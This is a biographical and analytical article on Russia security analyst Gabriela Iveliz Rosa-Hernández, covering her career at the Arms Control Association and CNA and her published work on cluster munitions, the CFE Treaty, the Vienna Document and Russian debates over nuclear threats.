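# Gabriela Iveliz Rosa-Hernández: career and published work on Russia and arms control

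## Education and career

Gabriela Iveliz Rosa-Hernández is a specialist in Russian security policy at CNA, a not-for-profit research organisation in Arlington, Virginia. Her subjects there include Russian strategic deterrence (how Moscow tries to discourage other states from attacking or opposing it), how the Russian armed forces think about war, and their medical service. From April 2022 to September 2023 she was a research associate at the Arms Control Association (ACA) in Washington, where she followed the erosion of agreements limiting conventional forces in Europe. Both jobs began after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the war is the background to most of her published work since.

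Rosa-Hernández entered the field of arms control through work on conventional weapons and has since written on nuclear matters as well. Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or military activity, along with the information exchanges and inspections that support them. An agreement may cap the number of missiles a state keeps, or it may only require the state to announce a large exercise in advance. Both kinds let rivals plan with less guesswork. Conventional weapons are those that are not nuclear, chemical or biological, such as tanks, artillery and combat aircraft, and they are covered by separate treaties. The main nuclear agreements of recent decades bound only Washington and Moscow, whereas the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (the CFE Treaty) capped five categories of heavy weapons across most of the continent.

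### Degrees and study abroad

She took a bachelor's degree in sociology at the University of Puerto Rico and then an international master's in Central and East European, Russian and Eurasian Studies at the University of Glasgow. The master's was an Erasmus Mundus degree, taught jointly by universities in several countries under a European Union scheme. The University of Glasgow's *EMJMD International Master in Central and East European, Russian and Eurasian Studies* (2020), a notice from about the time she was a student, describes a two-year course at three universities, with a further period for independent study. Graduates received three diplomas, from the University of Tartu in Estonia, Glasgow and another partner.

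The course still has roughly that structure. According to the current syllabus, the University of Glasgow's *Central & East European, Russian & Eurasian Studies (International Master) IntM*, students spend the first semester at Tartu, where they study research methods and start two regional languages. They then take options at Glasgow such as Russian foreign policy, Central Asian security and the breakaway territories of the former Soviet Union. In the second year, they go to a partner university in the region for a work placement and a dissertation. Some of this may have been different when Rosa-Hernández was a student. Her published profiles mention only Glasgow, so the university that awarded the third diploma remains unidentified.

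According to The Org's *Gabriela R*, a third-party profile, she finished the master's in December 2021. The profile also lists a semester of international relations at Saint Petersburg State University, a summer of Russian at the American University of Central Asia in Kyrgyzstan, and Russian and regional studies at Tbilisi State University in Georgia and Daugavpils University in Latvia. The site is a weaker source than an employer's page, but these places are consistent with the Arms Control Association's *Gabriela Iveliz Rosa Hernández*, a staff profile that the association updated after she left. It lists Russia, Latvia, Estonia, Poland, Georgia, Kyrgyzstan and Belgium among the countries where she lived and studied on scholarships. She speaks English, Russian and Spanish. Spanish is her native language, according to CNA's *Gabriela Rosa Hernandez*.

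Rosa-Hernández trained as an area specialist and has no publicly listed degree in law or engineering. Her main qualifications for analysing treaties and weapons are her ability to follow what Russian officials and military officers tell one another in Russian, and some years of living in countries neighbouring Russia.

### Internships and the FPRI fellowship

Her earliest research posts were internships and assistantships. She was a research intern at the International Crisis Group, which studies armed conflicts and recommends ways to prevent or end them, and at the Baltic Defence College in Tartu, where Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania train their senior officers. She also contributed to research on Russia's security policy for the US Department of Defense. The Arms Control Association (2022) also lists a research post at the University of Maryland, but gives no dates for any of these posts.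 She was later a consultant to the Crisis Group's Europe and Central Asia team, according to Just Security's *Gabriela Iveliz Rosa Hernández*, an undated author page from her time at CNA.

Rosa-Hernández was a research fellow in the Eurasia Program of the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), from July 2021 to April 2022 according to The Org. If those dates are right, the fellowship overlapped with the last months of her master's. Her next post, as a research associate at the Arms Control Association (ACA), was a staff job.

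The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) is a think tank in Philadelphia. Robert Strausz-Hupé, a strategist and ambassador, founded it in 1955, and it now has research programmes on US national security, Eurasia, Asia and Africa. FPRI takes no institutional positions and does no advocacy, so an article by one of its fellows represents only the writer's views.

### The Arms Control Association, 2022 to 2023

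ACA announced her appointment on 18 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and she started on 4 April. Julia Masterson, another research associate, had left earlier that month for the State Department's arms control office. The announcement covers Rosa-Hernández's degree and earlier employers, but neither it nor her later profiles indicate whether ACA advertised the job, approached her or acted on a recommendation.

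The timing suggests why ACA would have wanted someone who could read Russian and knew the Russian military. In the same newsletter, its staff reported that they had spent the weeks since the invasion explaining Russian nuclear threats to journalists, rebutting Kremlin disinformation and providing information on Russia's use of cluster munitions, which scatter many small explosives over a wide area. When she left, ACA thanked her for her Russian language skills and her knowledge of the Russian military.

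The Arms Control Association began in 1971 as a project of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and became independent the following year, according to its *50 Years of History and Accomplishments*. It is a membership organisation funded largely by foundations, including the Carnegie Corporation of New York, the MacArthur Foundation and the Ploughshares Fund, with some money from the Canadian and German governments. It describes its purpose as promoting public understanding of and support for arms control, which makes it an advocacy group as well as a research group. In September 2023, for instance, it was pressing Washington to send Moscow a concrete proposal for nuclear talks, and it had gathered more than 80 endorsements for a statement defending the treaty that bans nuclear test explosions.

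This influences ACA's choice of subjects but does not make its research unreliable. Its writers tend to start from the premise that limits on weapons are worth having and ask how governments might save or rebuild them. They write for policymakers, reporters and interested members of the public, so their pieces are short and focused on current events. The main outlet is *Arms Control Today*, a monthly journal that carries news reports and longer argued articles. Arms Control Today (2023) attributes the opinions in its pages to their authors alone, not to the association, its board or its donors. Readers can therefore take a signed argument there as the writer's own, even when it supports ACA's goals.

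At ACA, Rosa-Hernández did research and analysis, reported for the journal, and maintained the reference material on the association's website. In its farewell notice of 18 September 2023, the Arms Control Association (2023) highlighted two stories in which she had broken news, one on the CFE Treaty and one on the Vienna Document, an agreement under which European and North American states exchange information about their forces and exercises. It also mentioned a long article she co-wrote on reducing military risks in Europe. Journalists also began to seek her comments during these years. *The Wall Street Journal* spoke to her in August 2023 about Ukraine's naval drones, and CNA also lists *The New York Times* and *Time* among the outlets that have carried her comments.

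Three undated profiles still list her as a research associate at ACA: the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Gabriela Iveliz Rosa Hernández*, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Gabriela Iveliz Rosa-Hernández*, and an older copy of her ACA staff page, the Arms Control Association's *Gabriela Iveliz Rosa Hernández*. Their wording fits only the period between April 2022 and September 2023. ACA's updated profile confirms that the job ended in September 2023. The Org gives October, probably because it runs each job up to the start of the next.

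### CNA, from 2023

Rosa-Hernández joined CNA's Russia Studies Program in October 2023, according to The Org. The farewell notice gave her new title as "associate analyst", but CNA uses Associate Research Analyst. The newest dated page with that title is the note to a podcast episode, CNA's *Russia's Evolving Threat Perceptions* (2025), dated 22 October. She was still in the programme on 25 August 2026, when an author note described her only as a specialist in Russia's security policy. Associate Research Analyst is therefore her last confirmed title, though she may have been promoted since October 2025.

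She has also returned to the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), whose page *Gabriela I. Rosa-Hernandez* lists her as a Non-Resident Fellow in the Eurasia Program, a role she holds alongside her job at CNA. The page is undated but probably recent, because its account of her recent research matches the August 2026 author note almost word for word.

CNA has nearly 700 staff and two main parts, according to the summary of its *The Future of Russia's Military Elite* (2026). The Institute for Public Research works for federal, state and local government, and the Center for Naval Analyses is the Navy's federally funded research and development centre. Such centres are private bodies that a US government department pays over the long term for outside analysis. CNA and the Center for Naval Analyses are sometimes confused, and ACA and Just Security both give Rosa-Hernández's employer as the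 Center for Naval Analyses.

The Russia Studies Program does open-source research, using public material such as journals, laws, news reports and satellite images. CNA (2025) traces the practice to its studies of Soviet naval doctrine in the 1960s. The programme writes reports and runs workshops and wargames for American military and civilian leaders. Some of its studies are classified, so Rosa-Hernández's public reports may be only part of her work there.

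Rosa-Hernández wrote *The Future of Russia's Military Elite* (Gorenburg, Waller and colleagues, 2026), an August report on how Russian officers reach the top, with three other main authors. The Russia Strategic Initiative of US European Command, the headquarters for American forces in Europe, funded it under a Navy contract, and a CNA research director approved the text in May. The team built four datasets from public sources, covering the promotions of generals and admirals, awards of the Hero of Russia medal, wartime dismissals and arrests, and the careers of senior commanders since 2000. The team found that officers who became major generals before the age of 46 were more likely to reach three- or four-star rank.

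The same four writers summarised the work for a wider audience in *War on the Rocks*, an online magazine on defence. They found that the average term of a military district commander had fallen from 2.9 years before the war to 1.0 since it began. They also named likely successors to Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff. Gorenburg, Waller and colleagues (2026) concede in *Russia's Next Top General* that most of the senior posts have had only six to eight holders, too few for statistical analysis, so the forecasts rest on career patterns that the war may already be changing.

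ACA seems unlikely to publish such a study, which recommends no treaty and takes no side in a policy debate. The four writers say intelligence analysts and scholars can use it to identify which generals to watch. Attribution also differs between the two texts. A CNA report presents CNA's best opinion at the time of issue, with a disclaimer that it is not the Navy's official position, while the magazine article presents the four writers' views and not necessarily CNA's. A signed article is a better guide to Rosa-Hernández's own views, and a jointly written report is mainly evidence of what she has worked on. Neither text indicates which parts were hers.

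Her field has shifted as she has changed employers. ACA listed her interests as the Russian military and conventional arms control. CNA's undated profile lists Russian strategic deterrence first but still includes conventional and nuclear arms control. By August 2026, her author note no longer mentioned arms control and instead listed deterrence, battlefield medicine and Russian military thought.

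### Forms of her name

Rosa Hernández is a Spanish-style double surname. Some publishers hyphenate it, some drop the accent, and some shorten or omit her middle name, Iveliz. A search for one spelling can miss much of her work, and an index may list her under R or H.

| Form of the name | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Gabriela Iveliz Rosa Hernández | Arms Control Association profile; Just Security; Chicago Council on Global Affairs |
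| Gabriela Iveliz Rosa-Hernández | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists |
| Gabriela I. Rosa-Hernández | Arms Control Association newsletter, March 2022 |
| Gabriela Iveliz Rosa-Hernandez | CNA podcast, 2025; report by Gorenburg and colleagues, 2026 |
| Gabriela I. Rosa-Hernandez | Foreign Policy Research Institute profile; magazine article by Gorenburg and colleagues, 2026 |
| Gabriela Rosa Hernandez, Gabriela I. Rosa Hernandez | CNA profile |

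## Reporting and treaty arguments, 2022 to 2023

Much of what Rosa-Hernández published in 2022 and 2023 was news reporting for ACA's journal, *Arms Control Today*. In these pieces she recorded what governments, officials and campaigners did and said, and her own opinions show only in her choice of material and an occasional phrase. She argued openly in two articles about the CFE Treaty, which she wrote with Alexander Graef of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg.

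### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter small explosives, some of which fail to detonate and remain dangerous for years. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer such weapons. Russia, Ukraine and the United States never joined. *States Condemn All Cluster Munitions Use* (2023), Rosa-Hernández's news report in the October issue, covered the members' annual meeting in Geneva from 11 to 14 September.

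The members adopted a final document condemning any use of the weapons "by any actor" and expressing grave concern about their use in Ukraine. Rosa-Hernández called this a rebuke of Russia, Ukraine and the United States. The passages she quotes do not name any of the three as an offender, so "rebuke" is her interpretation. It is a fair one because Russian and Ukrainian forces had both used cluster munitions and the United States was supplying them to Ukraine. The Biden administration had decided on 7 July to send Ukraine thousands of the weapons, worth up to $250 million, and announced a second transfer on 21 September, a week after the meeting closed.

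She gave both sides of the dispute over the cluster munition transfers, though critics got more space than defenders. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief, had defended the first transfer as a way to keep Ukrainian guns supplied while Western factories raised production. Kyiv now also wanted M26 rockets, each of which scatters 644 bomblets over 200 by 100 metres. Titus Peachy, a campaigner with the US Cluster Munition Coalition, told her that the artillery rounds already on their way held 70 to 80 bomblets each, and that the rockets would be even more indiscriminate. The journal's publisher, the Arms Control Association, had already taken a side. *Cluster Munitions Are Prohibited by the Majority of the World's Nations* (2023), its July statement, described the weapons as having limited military value.

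The casualty figures in her report come from the Cluster Munition Monitor, an annual survey by a coalition of campaign groups. It counted 1,172 people killed or injured worldwide in 2022, the most since the survey began in 2010, and 916 of them were in Ukraine. Civilians made up 95 per cent of the reported casualties, according to Global Issues' *Record civilian cluster munitions victims as experts urge global ban* (2023). Attacks caused 890 of the Ukrainian casualties, according to the news site Common Dreams, so unexploded remnants accounted for few of them. All of these casualties occurred before any American cluster munitions reached Ukraine. Rosa-Hernández attributes most of the 2022 casualties to Russian use and mentions the American transfers only as a reason experts expected more casualties in later years.

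Her report wrongly gives the convention 123 states-parties, meaning states fully bound by it. That total includes countries that had signed without ratifying. The Arms Control Association's *Cluster Munitions at a Glance*, a July 2023 fact sheet that names her as a contact, lists 110 states-parties and 13 other signatories. The number of states-parties had reached 112 by September, according to the Associated Press story in TribLive, *The U.S. sent cluster munitions to Ukraine*. Her report also quotes Iraq's ambassador, who correctly said that 123 states had "signed or ratified" the convention. She had been more careful earlier that year in *U.S. Said Mulling Cluster Munitions Request* (2023), published about six months before Washington agreed to Kyiv's request, where she wrote that more than 110 countries banned the weapon.

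In August 2023 Lithuania's defence minister, Arvydas Anušauskas, proposed leaving the convention. Askew (2023), writing in *The Moscow Times*, blamed the proposal partly on the precedent set by the American transfer. Lithuania left in March 2025, the first state to do so. The convention remains in force for more than 100 others.

### Other reports, and who covered autonomous weapons

Rosa-Hernández also reported on nuclear diplomacy, usually with a colleague. She and Leanne Quinn covered U.S. complaints about other states' compliance in *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (2022). With Daryl Kimball, ACA's executive director, she wrote *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty* (2022) and then *Russia Blocks NPT Conference Consensus Over Ukraine* (2022), about the failed conference to review the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Outside the journal, she wrote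 an article for *Trust & Verify*, the bulletin of the London verification group VERTIC. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trust & Verify (VERTIC)*, the article was about how the United States could arm Ukraine while limiting the risks of weapons going astray and the conflict escalating.

Of her work in these years, *Iran Supplies Arms to Russia* (November 2022) came closest to covering new military technology. It reported on the drones that Russia was firing at Ukrainian cities, including the Shahed-136, which circles over an area and then explodes on its target. Rosa-Hernández wrote that Iran's sales violated the UN Security Council resolution endorsing the 2015 nuclear deal. She cited the State Department's argument that the resolution restricted exports of drones able to fly 300 kilometres or more, and she included the Russian and Iranian denials. The rest of the report covers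 the missiles that Iran might send next and the air defences that Ukraine was seeking. It does not discuss how the drones find their targets, or whether they could choose them without a human operator.

Michael Klare wrote ACA's known coverage of autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. He was a senior visiting fellow at the association and had been a professor of peace and security studies for more than thirty years. In *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, Klare (2022) described how Russia, the United States and a few other states had blocked binding limits at a UN conference, a few months before Rosa-Hernández joined ACA. In *Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons*, Klare (2023) covered the continuing dispute between governments that wanted voluntary codes and those that wanted a ban or binding restrictions.

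Klare also wrote *Assessing the Dangers*, ACA's February 2023 report on emerging technology, on his own. He based its chapters on articles he had published between 2018 and 2020. His acknowledgements thank Kimball, the policy analyst Shannon Bugos, an intern and a production editor, but do not mention Rosa-Hernández.

No known article from her time at the Arms Control Association covers autonomous weapons or emerging technology. A short piece could still exist, because the surviving copies of the association's list of her work, which ran to at least twelve pages, give dates without titles. No known evidence supports describing her as a specialist in autonomous weapons.

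### The Vienna Document letter

Under the Vienna Document, the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) supply military data every December and accept a limited number of inspections. In *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023), published in March, Rosa-Hernández revealed that Moscow had refused to hand over its data for 2023. Her main evidence was a letter from Konstantin Gavrilov, the head of Russia's arms control delegation in Vienna, which the journal had obtained. The report was one of two stories for which ACA praised her when she left.

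Gavrilov wrote that Russia had withheld its data because the Czech Republic had stopped carrying out its commitments towards Russia, and because Ukraine had said it would not take part in the exchange. He wrote that any data Russia gave the other members would certainly reach those two countries. An official from another OSCE state told Rosa-Hernández that 50 states had supplied their data and four more, including Ukraine, had done so late. Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had sent nothing for years, so Russia was the only state that had newly stopped supplying data.

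Gavrilov confirmed the refusal to the Russian outlet RBC within days, and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin refuses to disclose military data to OSCE members* (2023) credited ACA with reporting it first. Her article misdates the letter to 16 January 2022. The correct year is 2023, since Gavrilov was explaining why Russia had missed a deadline in December 2022, and Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023) gives that year. Graef cites her article and repeats the wrong year in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, a chapter for the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

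Towards the end of the report she gives her own judgement that Moscow, by hiding its forces, was signalling a return to "full scale strategic ambiguity". Her later arguments repeatedly treat openness or secrecy about an army as a signal, and CNA describes "the signaling benefits of military transparency" as one of her main subjects at ACA. She probably also wrote or co-wrote *How Russia's retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security* (2023), an opinion piece published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists the same month, since the magazine has an author page for her from this period.

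### What the CFE Treaty required

Unlike the Vienna Document, which is a political commitment, the CFE Treaty was legally binding, and it limited weapons as well as requiring states to report them. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could each keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 heavy artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*. The members of each alliance divided its total into national limits. Further limits by zone stopped either side from massing its ground weapons in central Europe or on the northern and southern flanks. The limits were meant to make it impossible to prepare a large surprise attack without breaking the treaty.

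Data and inspections made the limits enforceable. Each year every member reported the number, types and locations of its weapons, and the others could send inspectors to its bases to check the report. Members had carried out about 6,000 inspections by the end of 2008. Estimates of the equipment they destroyed range from 50,000 to more than 70,000 pieces, and Graef notes that the figure depends on the years counted.

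The treaty began to fail when the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991. Several of the pact's former members later joined NATO, so limits divided between two alliances no longer reflected which countries were allied. In 1999 the treaty's members agreed on a new version with a separate ceiling for each country. NATO states refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, and Russia suspended its participation in December 2007. In 2011 the United States and its allies stopped giving Russia their data and admitting its inspectors, though they continued to apply the treaty to all other members. Russia gave formal notice in June 2023 that it would withdraw on 7 November.

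### The case for keeping the treaty

That left 29 members to decide whether the treaty was still worth having. In *Why the West Should Stick with Conventional Arms Control in Europe*, published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute in September 2023, Rosa-Hernández and Graef argued that it was. On Bluesky, where she posts as Gabriela I. Rosa, Rosa-Hernández called this "an unpopular argument" and summarised it as the view that dropping the treaty might not add much to NATO members' security at the moment.

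Rosa-Hernández and Graef concede that the treaty's ceilings had become largely irrelevant. Germany, for example, was entitled to more than 4,000 tanks and had fewer than 350. They argue that the treaty's remaining value was in its data exchange and inspections, which still gave NATO useful information about the forces of Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Moldova. They write that all 29 members were still exchanging data every year. This is slightly overstated, since Graef later wrote that Ukraine had in effect stopped applying the treaty when Russia invaded in February 2022.

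Next they argue that such measures give warning. Inspections cannot stop a government from going to war, but they make deception harder, and a state's sudden refusal to allow them is itself a warning sign. They cite Russia before the 2022 invasion, when exchanged data gave NATO additional signs that Russian forces were changing their posture. But the data came from the Vienna Document and another OSCE exchange. Russia had supplied no detailed CFE data since 2007, so the example supports transparency in general better than it supports the CFE Treaty.

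Rosa-Hernández and Graef also make a less familiar argument about deterrence, concluding that NATO had more to gain from showing its strength than from hiding it. A threat to defend an ally works only if the adversary believes that the defender has the forces and the will to act. Russia was losing massive amounts of equipment in Ukraine while NATO states were rearming, and even Russian analysts doubted that Moscow could sustain a conventional war against the alliance.

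They then address the objection that NATO states would be accepting limits their main adversary had abandoned, some of which might soon matter. Poland planned an army of 300,000 by 2035, while a companion agreement to the treaty allowed it 234,000 land-based personnel. Belarus was a more immediate problem because the treaty forbade members to pass data to outsiders, but the authors had little doubt that Belarus shared what it received with Russia. They answer that the imbalance in obligations had lasted for more than fifteen years without much harm, and that a war between NATO and Russia would in any case depend heavily on long-range missiles, drones and electronic warfare, none of which the treaty covered.

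That answer weakens their own case, because if the treaty left out the weapons that would matter most, the data NATO collected under it was worth less too. They also don't explore a tension in their argument about Belarus. On their theory of deterrence, NATO should want Moscow to see how strong its forces are, so a leak through Minsk would be partly useful.

Their last argument does not depend on Russia's behaviour. Any ceasefire in Ukraine would leave large forces facing each other, and somebody might have to monitor them. Inspectors learn by carrying out inspections, and a country that disbands its teams will struggle to rebuild them. The authors therefore recommend keeping the treaty on standby. This seems the most durable part of their case, though it justifies preserving the inspectors' skills more clearly than preserving the treaty.

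John Erath, senior policy director at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research and advocacy group, was blunter. He told Voice of America that the treaty had "been dead for many years" and that the implications of Russia's move were "pretty much zero". He saw one practical change. Russia would no longer receive the other members' annual reports, which it had been getting without supplying its own.

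The two sides disagreed less than it seems, because Rosa-Hernández and Graef also thought that Russia's withdrawal changed little in practice. The treaty had not operated between Russia and NATO since 2011, but many of the other members were still exchanging data and hosting inspectors, and the two writers wanted to preserve this. Erath's complaint about the data holds only indirectly. NATO states had stopped sending theirs to Moscow in 2011, but Russia could still learn much of it through Belarus, and this problem helped decide the matter.

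### NATO's suspension and the second article

On 7 November 2023, the day Russia's withdrawal from the CFE Treaty took effect, NATO announced that its members would suspend the treaty "for as long as necessary" because they could not go on observing it while Russia ignored it. Rosa-Hernández, by then at CNA, and Graef responded in *The CFE Treaty's Demise and the OSCE*, published in Just Security on 13 December. They were unconvinced by NATO's reason, since its members had done just that for more than fifteen years, and thought "the real problem" was Belarus.

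In June 2022, Belarus announced that it was ready to resume inspections, four months after Russian troops had invaded Ukraine partly from Belarusian territory. NATO members then had to choose between admitting inspectors from a country that was assisting Russia's war and turning them away, which might break the treaty. Poland stopped applying the treaty to Belarus in March 2023, and Belarus retaliated that October against Poland and the Czech Republic. NATO members lawfully avoided the choice over inspectors by suspending the treaty altogether. Gavrilov had made much the same complaint about the Vienna Document, that information given to one member would reach an enemy.

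NATO stopped short of withdrawal, and the authors suspect that its members could not have agreed on it. Germany said it would keep to its national ceilings and was willing to continue sharing data with interested European countries. Poland suspended the treaty indefinitely and reserved the right to leave. By the end of the year, according to Graef, 19 of the 29 remaining members had formally notified the Netherlands, which keeps the treaty's records, that they were suspending it.

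By December, Rosa-Hernández and Graef had changed their minds about what the treaty could still do. In September they had counted NATO's commitment to arms control as a reason to keep the treaty on standby, but now they wrote that there was "no way back" and dismissed much of what remained of conventional arms control as "virtue signaling". NATO had said it would return only if Russia rejoined the treaty or ended the war, and they thought neither was likely. They still valued inspections, and warned that the suspension would probably shrink national inspection teams, some of which already had only a handful of people.

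They now placed more hope in the Vienna Document. Because it is not legally binding, governments can apply some parts and not others without creating what the authors call "legal traps". Policymakers had told them there was no consensus for ending it. But they expected growing pressure for states to share less information and admit fewer inspectors as the war went on.

For the longer term they wanted new kinds of agreement. They argued that counting tanks was no longer enough, because an attacker could now achieve surprise with precision missiles and drones, whose range and mobility also make regional limits less useful. As first steps they proposed that states disclose how many of these weapons they have and, if possible, where they keep them in peacetime, and that officers discuss how they would use them. They thought managing military incidents between Russia and the West should come before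 any of this. The proposals are brief and leave out how inspectors would verify a count of small drones and why Moscow would agree to one.

### Press comments and later work on European security

Rosa-Hernández's press comments from this period are harder to trace than her articles. The Arms Control Association's record of media citations shows that the *New York Sun* cited her on 20 September 2023 in a story about Russia seeking munitions from Iran, but it does not reproduce her words. When Belarus suspended the treaty towards its two neighbours, she posted on 20 October 2023 that this would make for "an interesting meeting" of the members in November.

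She returned to European security in early 2025, when the International Crisis Group published a report on it. On 1 February she wrote on Bluesky that she was glad to have contributed and to have worked with Olga Oliker, whom she called her mentor. She did not say in the post which part of the work was hers, so the report's conclusions cannot be taken as her own views.

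## Research on Russian nuclear threats and strategy

At CNA, Rosa-Hernández turned from treaties to what Russian officials, officers and experts think nuclear weapons can do for their country. CNA published three of her reports on the subject between September 2024 and October 2025. All three rely heavily on Russian-language texts, so their value depends on how much those texts reveal about the Russian state's intentions.

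### Reading Russian military writing

*Moscow Does Not Believe in Tears* (Fink, Rosa-Hernandez and Overfield, 2024) takes its approach from Alexei Arbatov, a Russian scholar and former policy practitioner. Arbatov observed in 2010 that a very small circle makes Russia's nuclear policy in secret, while an unusually broad public debates it. He described three groups: senior officials, who make the decisions; military planners and scholars at Defence Ministry institutes, who prepare the options; and civilian experts, who say a great deal but have little influence on plans.

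The military texts matter because *Military Thought*, the General Staff's journal, carries articles by officers at the academies and institutes that develop the theory behind Russian war plans. Some frequent contributors work at the Defence Ministry's 27th research institute, which helps the General Staff with modelling and planning. A proposal from such a writer is closer to policy than one in a newspaper column, though it may never be adopted.

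The three authors concede that they do not know how these articles influence classified plans and rarely learn what officials discuss privately. They found no military article about using non-strategic nuclear weapons (shorter-range weapons meant for a battle or region, also called tactical) earlier in a regional war, although US government assessments suggested that Russia was relying on them more. Officers may have thought the subject too provocative to print, or they may have considered it settled. Civilian writing is also hard to interpret because some of it may be meant to frighten Western readers.

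### The debate over nuclear threats

Anya Fink began the study, and Rosa-Hernández took charge after Fink left CNA for the Congressional Research Service in February 2024. Fink wrote most of the section on military analysts, Rosa-Hernández led the work on civilian experts, and Cornell Overfield led the work on declaratory policy, which is what a government says publicly about when it would use nuclear weapons. They examined more than 200 official speeches, articles and news items, 60 pieces by civilian experts, and 50 articles from *Military Thought*, nearly all from February 2022 to November 2023. They asked the same seven questions about each set, including whether the writer's views mattered, how well Russia's threats had worked and what Russia should change.

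All three groups broadly believed that nuclear weapons had kept NATO forces out of the war but had not stopped Western arms from reaching Ukraine. In March 2023, Putin himself appeared to accept that the West had crossed Russia's red lines on arms deliveries. Fink and colleagues caution that nobody can tell how much Russia's threats, rather than the mere existence of its arsenal, helped keep NATO forces out.

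The sharpest public argument followed a June 2023 article by Sergei Karaganov, a foreign policy expert close to Russia's Security Council. Karaganov wrote that Western governments armed Ukraine because they did not believe Russia would ever use nuclear weapons. He wanted Russia to lower its threshold for nuclear use and move up a "deterrence-escalation ladder", though he never specified its steps. If the aid continued, he wanted Russia to strike a NATO country such as Poland. He thought this policy would minimize the risk of nuclear retaliation, and that China and India would eventually forgive Russia.

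Most of the experts who replied to Karaganov rejected the strike, including some who shared his frustration. Dmitry Trenin, the most prominent sympathiser, doubted that the West would stand by. Ivan Timofeev asked what Russia would do if the first strike failed, since it would then have to choose between losing the war and launching more and larger strikes. Arbatov and two colleagues expected NATO to respond with a massive conventional attack on Russian forces. Arbatov said in an interview that if Karaganov knew how to avoid retaliation, he should tell the General Staff, which had been working on the problem for decades. The central question was whether Washington would risk nuclear war for an ally in eastern Europe, and none of the writers could prove either answer.

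Karaganov put his case to Putin in public at the Valdai conference in October 2023, and Putin answered that he saw no need to change the doctrine. Steven Pifer of the Brookings Institution and other outside analysts thought this showed that Karaganov's views differed from the Kremlin's. Rosa-Hernández is more cautious in her section. She points out that Putin praised the experts' patriotism and that Karaganov went on publishing, and she suggests that the Kremlin might be discussing some of the proposals. Her evidence is thin, since a commentator can keep writing without the Kremlin's encouragement.

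Later events supported her caution, however. The 2020 doctrine had allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack threatened "the very existence of the state". By the end of 2024, Russia had lowered that threshold to a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity and extended it to Belarus. Rosa-Hernández and Decker Eveleth, another CNA analyst, discuss the change in *The ‘Zapad’ exercise and how Lukashenko learned to love the Bomb* (2025), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The revision does not show that Karaganov persuaded anyone, and it stopped well short of the strike he wanted. Rosa-Hernández has also worked with Alexander Graef on a paper about the Karaganov debate, but its publication is unconfirmed.

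The officers disagreed about how Russia should use threats. V. V. Sukhorutchenko and two colleagues at the 27th institute wanted Russia's leaders to be more explicit about their red lines and the kinds of target Russia might hit. Writers from the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based intercontinental missiles, preferred visible demonstrations, such as raising the readiness of missile units or openly preparing a launch. A. K. Mar'in of the General Staff Academy thought military threats were not enough alone and wanted to combine them with political, economic and information pressure. The rocket officers had an interest in the outcome because they were recommending a larger role for their own service, and some were also defending its budget.

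These debates were a poor guide to the boldest step Russia took in the period, the decision to station nuclear weapons in Belarus. According to Fink and colleagues, none of the three groups appears to have advocated it beforehand. This is a serious limit on the method, because the texts show which options Russian experts consider respectable, and the Kremlin may choose others.

The authors advise Western governments to take Russian nuclear signals seriously and to rehearse how allies would respond to different Russian moves. They also recommend preserving inspection expertise until arms control becomes possible again. Rosa-Hernández had made the same argument in 2023 for keeping the CFE Treaty on standby.

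### Older fears, reinforced by the war

Rosa-Hernández was the sole author of *The Shooting Party*, which CNA published in September 2025. In it, she examines whether the war in Ukraine has changed what Russian military thinkers fear from the United States and NATO. She concludes that the war has mostly strengthened their existing fears.

She gives three reasons. Russia's view of the threats it faces has not changed. Because of its losses in Ukraine, Russian military thinkers consider the country even weaker against NATO in conventional forces. They also still expect a war with NATO to open with a massive attack from air and space on command posts and nuclear forces, a scenario they inherited from Soviet planners.

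The two American programmes that worry Russia most are Prompt Global Strike and missile defence. Prompt Global Strike is an effort to develop conventional weapons that could hit any target in the world within an hour, perhaps destroying Russian nuclear forces before they could launch. Missile defence, most recently the Golden Dome project, might stop the missiles that survived.

In a 2023 article covered in the earlier CNA report, I. R. Fazletdinov of the Strategic Rocket Forces and V. I. Lumpov of a Defence Ministry information institute quantified this fear. They imagined a surprise conventional attack that destroyed at least 65 to 70 per cent of Russia's nuclear force. American missile defences would stop at least another 35 to 40 per cent, leaving Russia nothing to retaliate with. The figures reflect what the two writers believe Washington is planning, not the measured capabilities of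 American weapons.

Rosa-Hernández records Russian writers' concerns about commercial satellite companies that help Ukraine, possible American deployments in Finland and Sweden, and Ukraine's growing ability to strike inside Russia. Although these concerns look new, she treats them as extensions of older fears, largely because the Russian writers do. For example, they describe Ukraine as a forward base for Western attack.

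This is a fair account of how Russian officers interpret the war, but the finding of continuity depends partly on how broadly they define the old threats. If every Ukrainian drone counts as part of a Western attack, very little could count as a new danger. The finding still helps explain the debate over nuclear threats, because officers who expect the same attack as before and think their own army is weaker have more reason to want those threats to be believed.

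### Escalation management and Belarus

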